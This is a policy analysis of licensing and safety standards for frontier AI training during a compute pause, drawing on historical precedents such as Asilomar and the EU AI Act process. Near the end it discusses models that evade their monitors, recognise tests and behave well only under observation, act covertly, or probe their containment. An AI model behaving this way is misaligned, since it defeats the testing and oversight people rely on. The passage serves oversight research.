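| 2023 US order | Report to the government | 10^26 FLOP | 9 to 10 months |
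| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal testing before release | 10^26 FLOP | 9 to 10 months |

A low compute threshold catches more of the dangerous runs but creates far more paperwork. An authority that set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP would have to review runs by universities and ordinary companies as well as by the dozen or so frontier developers.

### Who would issue it

Smith considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible regulators. Commerce already runs export controls on chips. Energy has the national laboratories, with their supercomputers and knowledge of nuclear secrets. He found no perfect fit in the existing government, and thought the ability to react quickly might be the regulator's most important quality.

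Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office that tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under agreements with them. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Expanding this office would be the quickest choice because it already has staff and contacts.

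ControlAI prefers an independent commission with members from both parties, funded by fees on the companies it regulates. This structure would protect licence decisions from the sitting president, but the Senate would have to confirm the commissioners, which would delay the first decisions. The government could avoid that delay by letting the Commerce office decide the first applications while the Senate considered the nominees.

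China already has a form of release licence. Its internet regulator published draft rules for public chatbots in April 2023, put them into force that August and cleared the first services before the end of the month. The rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, so they would need new tests for catastrophic risks, but the office and procedure already exist and developers are used to asking permission. In a pause that began with two countries, each government could license its own developers and notify the other of every licence it issued.

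### One application from filing to decision

A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to train a general-purpose model after a pause has begun to ease. The run would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP and take about 43 days at a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The data centre's owner already has a cluster licence, so the authority knows the chips' serial numbers and inspectors have meters and network taps in place.

On day 1 Alder files its application. The application gives the size and purpose of the run, the names of everyone who will be able to copy the model's weights, the tests Alder will carry out, the results that would make it stop, and how it would shut the model down. Smith and ControlAI propose similar requirements. The authority's staff check the application for gaps and find that Alder hasn't said how it would prevent an employee from taking the weights home. Alder supplies that plan on day 20.

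Over the next 40 days, one group of reviewers visits the data centre and tries to get past its security. Another reads Alder's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The reviewers also repeat some of Alder's tests on its previous model to see whether the company reports its results honestly.

The reviewers' main concern is that Alder planned to test the new model only after training had finished, when a dangerous ability could already have been present for weeks. Alder agrees to pause training and test the model after every 10^25 FLOP, or about every two weeks. On day 75 the authority issues a six-month licence for this run, at this site, up to this size. It publishes its reasons with the trade secrets removed.

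At the second stop, the tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. Alder had listed this as a reason to stop, and has to report it within a day. The authority suspends the licence, and inspectors confirm from the power meters that the chips are idle. Alder gets a hearing within ten days, where it can propose better safeguards or a smaller model. If it finishes the run, it will still need a licence to release the result.

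An authority with five such review teams, each handling one application at a time, could decide about 24 applications a year, enough for a dozen developers filing twice a year. A thousand applications would take about 41 years.

### Who could suspend a licence

In the example, the authority stops the run first and hears the company's case afterwards. Most American proposals leave developers free to train and let the government intervene only in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems.

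Anthropic's own draft bill sets a higher bar. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

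Under this draft, the government has to prove to a judge that a model is dangerous. That is a useful check on a government that might misuse its powers, but a model's worst abilities may be hard to prove before it has done any harm. A training licence instead requires the developer to show that its plan is safe enough. A court could still review a suspension within days, as long as the chips stay off in the meantime.

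### Four regimes that the US set up in a hurry

Congress has several times created a system of control soon after a shock. Four cases show roughly how long each part takes.

| Regime | Law | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | August 1946 | January 1947 (5 months) | January 1947, since it took over an existing programme |
| Federal airport screening | November 2001 | February 2002 (3 months) | November 2002 (12 months) |
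| Controls on dangerous pathogens | June 2002 | September 2002 (3 months), first reports due | November 2003 (17 months), partly on provisional approvals |
| Chemical plant security | October 2006 | Rule in April 2007 (6 months), first plan approved in September 2012 (71 months) | About 2016 (roughly 10 years) |

The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of the American nuclear programme five months after President Truman signed the law that created it. He had named its five commissioners only in late October, and the Senate did not confirm them until the following April, after a bitter fight over the chairman. The commission could start work at once because the army handed over its laboratories, its factories and more than 40,000 workers, most of them employed by contractors.

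But the early commission ran a government monopoly, and private companies could not own a reactor. Congress changed this in August 1954. The commission issued its first construction permits for large private power stations 21 months later, in May 1956, and its first operating licence for a private power reactor in August 1957. Those dates are a better guide than the five months of 1946 for a body that has to judge other people's plans.

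After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The agency took over the existing private contracts in February 2002, sent its first federal screeners to Baltimore in April and met the deadline at 429 airports in November, having hired more than 40,000 people. Hiring this quickly was expensive, and the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to about $741 million. The agency also put screeners to work before it had finished their background checks, and later dismissed more than a thousand of them.

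The anthrax letters of 2001 led to a law on dangerous pathogens in June 2002. Laboratories had about three months to report which of these pathogens they held. The government published its main rule in December, and it took effect in February 2003. Full compliance was due that November, but the FBI had to check everyone with access to the pathogens and could not finish the checks in time. The government gave provisional approval to laboratories and staff who had filed their papers, so research could continue.

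Regulating chemical plants took far longer. Congress passed the law in October 2006 and gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write the rules. The department met that deadline. Tens of thousands of sites then filled in a questionnaire, and the riskiest had to submit security plans. The department approved its first plan in September 2012. The next year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,120 remaining plans would take another seven to nine years. The department changed its methods and cleared most of them by about 2016. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023.

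### Why the rules came faster than the reviews

A few dozen officials can write a rule in six months if Congress lets them skip the usual rounds of public comment, since they have only one text to produce. The pathogen and chemical rules both took effect as "interim final" rules, which an agency can enforce before it has settled every objection. Airport screening was also quick, despite the huge amount of work, because every airport followed much the same procedure and nobody had to decide whether an airport deserved a licence.

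A review takes longer because each site is different. The chemical law added to the delay by forbidding the department from requiring any particular security measure. A plant could choose its own mix of fences, guards and cameras, as long as it met 18 general standards. Reviewers therefore had to judge each plan as a whole. The programme's managers admitted in an internal memo in 2011 that many reviewers lacked the training to do this.

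A safety case lets an AI developer choose how to show that its system is safe, so reviewers would have to judge each case individually. A fixed limit on training compute is easier to enforce because inspectors can apply it the same way everywhere, as they do with airport screening rules. A licensing authority could therefore begin with fixed limits and standard security rules, and reserve individual reviews for the few runs that exceed the limits.

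Data centres are the most likely source of a backlog. The chip count described earlier was based on an assumed 3,400 sites, slightly more than the backlog of chemical security plans in 2013. If each site had to submit its own plan, the authority could spend the whole pause reviewing them. It could instead give most owners a licence with standard conditions, which would take effect when they registered their chips. Inspectors would check compliance during their visits.

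Provisional approvals would be riskier for AI than for pathogens. A laboratory that had worked safely with anthrax for years could reasonably continue while the FBI checked its staff. A new frontier model has no such record, so the authority would have to withhold approval until it finished its review, and impatient developers would press it to decide quickly.

### How fast AI rules have moved

The United States has already started one AI reporting requirement within 90 days. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order included temporary thresholds so that reporting could begin before Commerce had set its own.

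On 29 January 2024, the White House reported on the executive order's first three months in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) noted that the government had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the reports. Commerce did not propose a permanent rule until September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

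The European Union moved much more slowly and produced more durable rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly covered, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help them, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

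The whole process took more than five years. The last step, from the Act's entry into force to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, took two years, as long as the longest proposed pause. The Act doesn't require a licence for training. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission can demand information, order changes or a recall, and impose fines.

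American states have been faster. California's governor signed a frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The legislature had already debated most of the questions over the stricter SB-1047, which he vetoed a year earlier. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires developers to get permission to train. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

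The FRONTIER Act would replace parts of all three with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They split the draft into separate bills because as many as eight committees could claim jurisdiction over it. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

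Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them want stricter AI rules. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, so a bad enough shock could speed up the process. Having a finished bill ready would help greatly.

### The American reviews of 2026

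The Trump administration has begun to review models without a licensing law. It postponed an executive order on AI at the last minute in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough, based on their hacking abilities. The order's section on the framework states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

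Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Officials apparently feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass method it had seen found only minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence.

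On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called this an ad hoc regulatory regime. Four days later Commerce relaxed the controls on Fable, and Anthropic restored access worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The shutdown had lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

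On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared the wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that usually sides with Democrats, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. It also noted that the administration had finished its voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it.

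These cases show that the US government can block a release within a day and clear one within two or three weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the reviews were, because the standards are secret. The legal basis is also weak. Commerce treated a foreigner's use of the model as an export, though it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill before Congress would give the department this power, which suggests that it did not have it before.

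One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. In *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Harvard Law Review explained that export rules cover the "release" of a technology, and that a user who gets an answer from a model never sees its weights or code. Export controls would be a poor tool for a pause in any case, because they can keep a finished model from foreigners but would not stop an American company from training a new one with American staff.

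In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Under the accord, internal and external auditors assess the safety of the companies' work, but compliance is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord could still save time later if it leads the companies to hire auditors and give them access to company records. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license outside assessors, and auditing firms that had already done a year of this work would be the obvious candidates for those licenses.

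### Options for slowing down at home

AI Futures Project suggests a sequence of rules that one government could impose on its own companies. It thinks the United States could start almost immediately, and that the rules would also slow China because the American models that Chinese developers could copy or steal would be less capable. It spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

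They would begin with the stopgap described earlier, in which companies use all their compute for inference. A second option would let some training resume. Each company would have to use, for example, 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Only serving outside customers would count towards the 70 percent, so a company could not use that share for the practice attempts that now make up much of training.

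Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share of their compute. A company would then have little reason to use that share for valuable secret work, since its rivals would get the results too. The government would also measure how fast models were improving and adjust the percentages. If these shares applied to the compute left after a 90 percent cut, the unrestricted part would be 0.5 percent of the original total.

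The third option restricts which AI models companies may use to build new AI. For example, they could be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project would choose either this option or the compute shares. The age limit needs no judgement about safety, but auditors would have to watch how thousands of engineers use AI at work.

AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option, in which independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to stay below it, including safer but less efficient designs. This is close to a licence based on a safety case.

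A risk of one percent a month, if it stayed constant for two years, would add up to 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21 percent. No assessor today can measure such a risk to within a percentage point. AI Futures Project admits that this option needs more preparation and gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm. The compute shares would be more realistic for the first year after a pause.

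### Large firms and concentrated power

Licensing tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and noted that prominent developers such as Altman had asked for it. Smith, who supports licensing, also warned that complicated rules could entrench a few dominant firms.

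The usual way to protect start-ups is to exempt small developers. The House discussion draft applied its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a well-funded company with no revenue could train a dangerous model without meeting those duties. A threshold based on training compute is safer and still exempts most companies.

A pause would entrench the leading companies even without licences. They would keep their trained models and their customers, while newcomers could not get the chips to catch up. The authority could reduce this advantage by reserving part of the permitted compute for new applicants and by making every licence expire. Brookings itself wanted technical standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them, so both sides would build much the same institution. They differ mainly on whether a developer must wait for its permission.

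The danger of political abuse seems more serious. The Center for American Progress warned that a president with secret control over model releases could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. It did not claim that this had happened. It accepted that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and asked for public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

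Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. ControlAI's two-party commission would spread power among several people. Fixed numerical limits would also leave officials less room to favour friends. In a joint pause, each government would also see the other's licences and could object to any that looked like a cover for military work.

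Another objection, made in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, is that malicious actors can ignore the requirement and train their models anyway. This is a strong argument against relying on licensing alone. During a pause, however, an unlicensed developer would also need chips that inspectors had not sealed and a data centre whose owner would risk its own licence. Finding both would be very hard for a training run on 20,000 chips, but not for one on ten.

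## Writing the safety standards for a restart

The authority in the example could suspend Alder's licence because Alder had named hacking ability in advance as a reason to stop. Whoever issues the licences, officials need written standards before large training runs resume. These must cover which abilities are reasons to stop, how testers look for them, and how much evidence a developer needs before it may continue.

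### Rules for testing and rules for passing

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop training. Tests show whether a model has reached it. Security levels set how hard the model must be to steal. Incident rules specify which accidents the developer must report and how quickly.

The safety case combines the evidence into one argument. Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI researchers adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the versions drafted for frontier AI so far.

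Any of these documents can combine procedural and substantive standards. Procedural standards specify who tests, when and with what access, while substantive standards specify what result is safe enough. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| | Procedural standard | Substantive standard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The developer names its thresholds before training | Training stops if the model can break into a well-defended network without help |
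| Tests | Outside testers get ten working days with the model at every planned stop | The model tries to evade its monitors in fewer than one of 1,000 tasks |
| Security | An outside team tries to steal the weights before training begins | The site can hold off a well-funded criminal group |
| Incidents | The developer reports a serious incident within one day | Any escape from the test environment suspends the licence |
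| Safety case | Reviewers with no stake in the company read it | The risk of a catastrophe during the run is below a stated figure |

Developers have mostly written the procedural half. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a policy on the dangers of their most capable models. These companies typically test models during training and before and after release. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings governments and AI companies together, wrote in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, in The Korea Times, that nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and he accused the companies of moving them as competition intensifies.

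These policies would also need to apply earlier in a model's development, because a standard for restarting training has to apply before there is a model to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's duties under both California's law and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment to models it has released and to some that it uses only internally.

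### The recombinant DNA pause

The closest precedent comes from biology. By 1973 scientists could cut and join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Many used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared the work might create an untreatable germ. That summer, participants at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

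Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In its report, published on 18 July, the group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to other viral DNA. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

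The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States. They argued for three days over draft rules from three working groups (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, which made the scientists more determined to finish the rules.

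The organisers spent that night writing a statement. In the morning the scientists backed a motion that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". At noon they approved the whole statement as a provisional text, with four or five votes against. Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

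The published version, Berg and four colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat in the laboratory. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and filtered or burned the exhaust air. Berg and his colleagues also wanted biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to multiply outside the laboratory.

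The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed that nobody should copy DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They called the risk levels they gave to other experiments interim, and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, according to Fredrickson. Detailed guidelines took another 16 months. The committee's draft of July 1975 drew many critical letters, most calling it too lax and others too strict. A new subcommittee rewrote it. In December the full committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item.

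NIH (1976) released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They took effect the same day in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar rules. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment.

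### Why 23 months were enough

The guidelines came 23 months after Berg's call, but scientists had usable interim rules after seven. Most of the work could resume under those rules while the committee argued over details. The call had also been narrow, so much of molecular biology never stopped.

The field's small size helped. Its leading researchers could fit into one conference centre, and few private companies used the technique yet. Many universities and other public laboratories depended on NIH funding, so a researcher who ignored the guidelines risked losing a grant. Congress considered twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson preferred guidelines anyway because NIH could revise them more easily than a law.

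This leverage was limited at first because the guidelines bound only research that NIH funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted them later, but they did not formally cover research without federal money. The National Library of Medicine credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with getting the few private laboratories to comply. NIH also delegated much of the daily supervision to local biosafety committees, which it required the institutions it funded to set up.

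Fredrickson saved time by taking a legal risk. He issued the guidelines before NIH had finished the environmental study that US law required. The final study came out in October 1977, and waiting for it would have lengthened the process to 39 months. He did not wait for other countries either. Britain wrote its own rules, and the scientific body advising European governments let each country choose between the British and the American ones, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts.

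Above all, the committee could write standards before anyone knew whether the experiments were dangerous, because microbiologists already had procedures for handling deadly germs. It could borrow its containment levels from those procedures and assign them based on guesses about risk. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, asked how anyone could learn the real hazard "without experimenting", and therefore without some risk. Containment let scientists run the experiments and learn from them. NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* only in January 1979, four and a half years after the call, once researchers had worked with it for years without harm.

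The 23 months therefore produced a good set of precautions but hardly any knowledge of what was safe. A later US pause on funding for risky pathogen research lasted more than three years.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Frontier AI also has few developers, and their safety staff could easily meet in one room. But these companies earn billions of dollars a year and no agency funds their safety work, so governments normally have nothing comparable to a grant to withhold. During a compute pause, a developer would need official permission to switch its chips back on. Governments could make compliance with interim standards a condition of that permission, much as NIH did with its funding, though they would need legal powers over private companies that NIH never needed over its grantees.

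Containment is harder to copy from biology. A weakened bacterium dies soon after it leaves the laboratory, whereas a stolen AI model works just as well on a thief's computers. AI developers also have to worry that a model will study its containment and look for a way out, which biologists did not have to worry about with microbes. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced tighter limits on its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

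OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. A company can evidently write new containment rules in weeks. But OpenAI itself wrote the rules, carried them out and decided they were sufficient, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether ten days had been enough.

A pause also limits how much researchers can learn from experience. The biologists got their evidence by doing more of the work they had worried about. AI researchers could still study existing models on the 1 to 10 percent of compute that stays on, but they could not observe a larger model being developed. Governments should therefore reserve part of the remaining compute for safety research from the beginning, or the drafters will finish knowing little more than when they started.

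### Europe's code of practice

Europe has recently written AI rules by two methods, one much faster than the other. The AI Act set general duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice was to explain how to meet them. The EU's AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the drafting on 30 September at an online meeting attended by nearly 1,000 people (European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024)).

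Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the participants commented on their drafts. The European Commission planned three rounds of drafting, with four working groups and two weeks for written comments after each meeting. AI companies had additional workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. The Commission expected a final text by May 2025 and received it on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Despite the delay, the experts finished in just over nine months, three weeks before the duties took effect.

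Companies can refuse to sign the code. They must comply with the Act either way, but signing gives them an agreed way to show that they do. The code had been in use for a year when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and those powers will not cover models already on the market until August 2027.

The code's safety chapter is fairly exact about procedure but much less exact about results. Signatories must, for example, send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers of the most capable models must also set their own risk levels and explain which they consider acceptable. Leaving this to developers let the experts avoid the hardest question, which probably helped them finish on time.

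### The technical standards that ran late

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write formal technical standards for these systems by the end of April 2025. That month, the two bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to Kroet (2025) in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

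Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, listed the causes. The subject was complex, the standards bodies had few resources and the timetable was tight from the start. Existing international standards didn't cover some of the Act's requirements, so the drafters had no text to borrow for those. They also had to reach consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standards work.

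In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an exceptional and temporary measure. They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

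The first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). In between, the Commission had to check that it matched the law. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's official journal (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The process took nearly 41 months, and the resulting standard is mostly procedural.

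Meanwhile, the EU had to delay the law's high-risk duties because the standards were not ready. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 16-month delay to the main group of duties would by itself take up two thirds of a 24-month pause.

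| | Recombinant DNA guidelines | EU code of practice | First European AI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | An expert committee at NIH | 13 independent experts | A very large standards committee |
| Who else had a say | Other scientists, then lawyers and the public | Over 1,000 people and organisations, through comments | National standards bodies, through consultation |
| Work began | July 1974 | September 2024 | May 2023 |
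| First usable text | February 1975 (7 months) | July 2025 (9 months) | July 2026 (about 38 months) |
| Final text in effect | June 1976 (23 months) | August 2025 (10 months) | October 2026 (nearly 41 months) |
| Main reason to comply | Loss of NIH funding | An agreed way to meet duties under the AI Act | Presumed compliance with the AI Act |

Both quick efforts gave the writing to a small group with a deadline and let everyone else comment. The slow one needed broad agreement before it could finish. Companies and the public may reject a small group's rules because they had little part in writing them, but a large committee does not guarantee acceptance either. Someone complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and mix of experts in the AI standards work.

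For a pause, governments could appoint perhaps 15 experts from the United States, China and a few other countries, and ask them to write interim standards within six to nine months. The governments would first have to agree on whom to appoint. Formal standards bodies could later turn the interim standards into permanent ones.

### What testers could establish in 2026

A small group can quickly write standards only for what it already understands. It would know most about outside testers' access to AI models, which has been improving. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Miailhe considered the plan a strong baseline, but argued that it can't come from a single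 company and that governments have to agree to it.

Embedded evaluators can see problems that a company would rather not publish. But unless the law protects them, they depend on the company for their desks, passwords and information. Without requiring new science, a standard could specify what they may see, how long they have with each model and whom they report to, and stop the company from dismissing them.

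In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. To apply such requirements, the government would need to measure capability reliably. AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as Epoch AI's index, which merges the results of many tests. It would add private tests, because developers can train a model to do well on public ones. Each serious danger also needs its own tests, because a model with a middling combined score might still be unusually good at designing viruses.

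Testers are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If the model breaks into a network, they know it can, but if it fails, they may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose.

Behaviour is harder still, as the hypothetical limit of one evasion in 1,000 tasks shows. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, testers who see no evasions in 3,000 tasks can be fairly confident that the model is within the limit, but only if it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that evades its monitors in 10 percent of real tasks, a hundred times the limit, might recognise 99.9 percent of tests and behave well in them. Testers would then see an evasion in only about one test in 10,000, and the model would have about a 74 percent chance of passing all 3,000.

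Models do recognise tests. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to act covertly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was probably in a test, and the team found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Those models are now old, and more capable ones are unlikely to be worse at spotting a test.

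The researchers knew about the awareness because they could read the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. This reasoning is among the best evidence testers have, but it may not stay readable. Schoen and colleagues found passages they could not interpret, in which o3 used ordinary words in strange ways. Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless, since the model may learn to leave out the revealing parts. Future models might also reason in numbers instead of words.

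Drafters could slow this loss by requiring developers to save the model's reasoning, let outside testers read it, and refrain from training the model to make its reasoning look better. Developers could also measure readability at each planned stop, such as by checking how often a reader can predict the model's answer from its reasoning. Following these rules would probably reduce performance somewhat, so developers would have an incentive to stop once they were competing again.

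### Safety cases for models that do not exist yet

A developer has to make the safety case for a training run before the model exists, whereas an ordinary safety case concerns a finished system that engineers can examine. The outside assessors that AI Futures Project proposes would depend on such advance arguments, and would also have to work out when a company's AI systems were helping to build their successors.

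In the Alder example, the main claim would be that training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP will not cause a catastrophe. Alder could argue that the model is unlikely to gain a dangerous ability between two stops, based on how quickly earlier models gained abilities during training. Alder could also argue that a dangerous model could not get out of the data centre, citing records of professional hackers trying and failing to break the isolation.

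The argument about isolation is stronger, because Alder can test it before training starts. It resembles the reasoning at Asilomar, where scientists who could not estimate the hazard made sure they could contain it. The argument about abilities relies on the new model developing like the old ones, and the abilities of larger models have often surprised researchers. Reviewers could ask for more frequent stops for testing, but the model's abilities could still jump abruptly between two tests.

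A third argument, that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could, is the weakest today. It depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests and on reading the model's reasoning, which may become unreadable. Researchers are trying to read a model's goals from its internal calculations, but nobody can yet do this reliably enough to base a training licence on the result.

### What drafters could finish, and what waits on research

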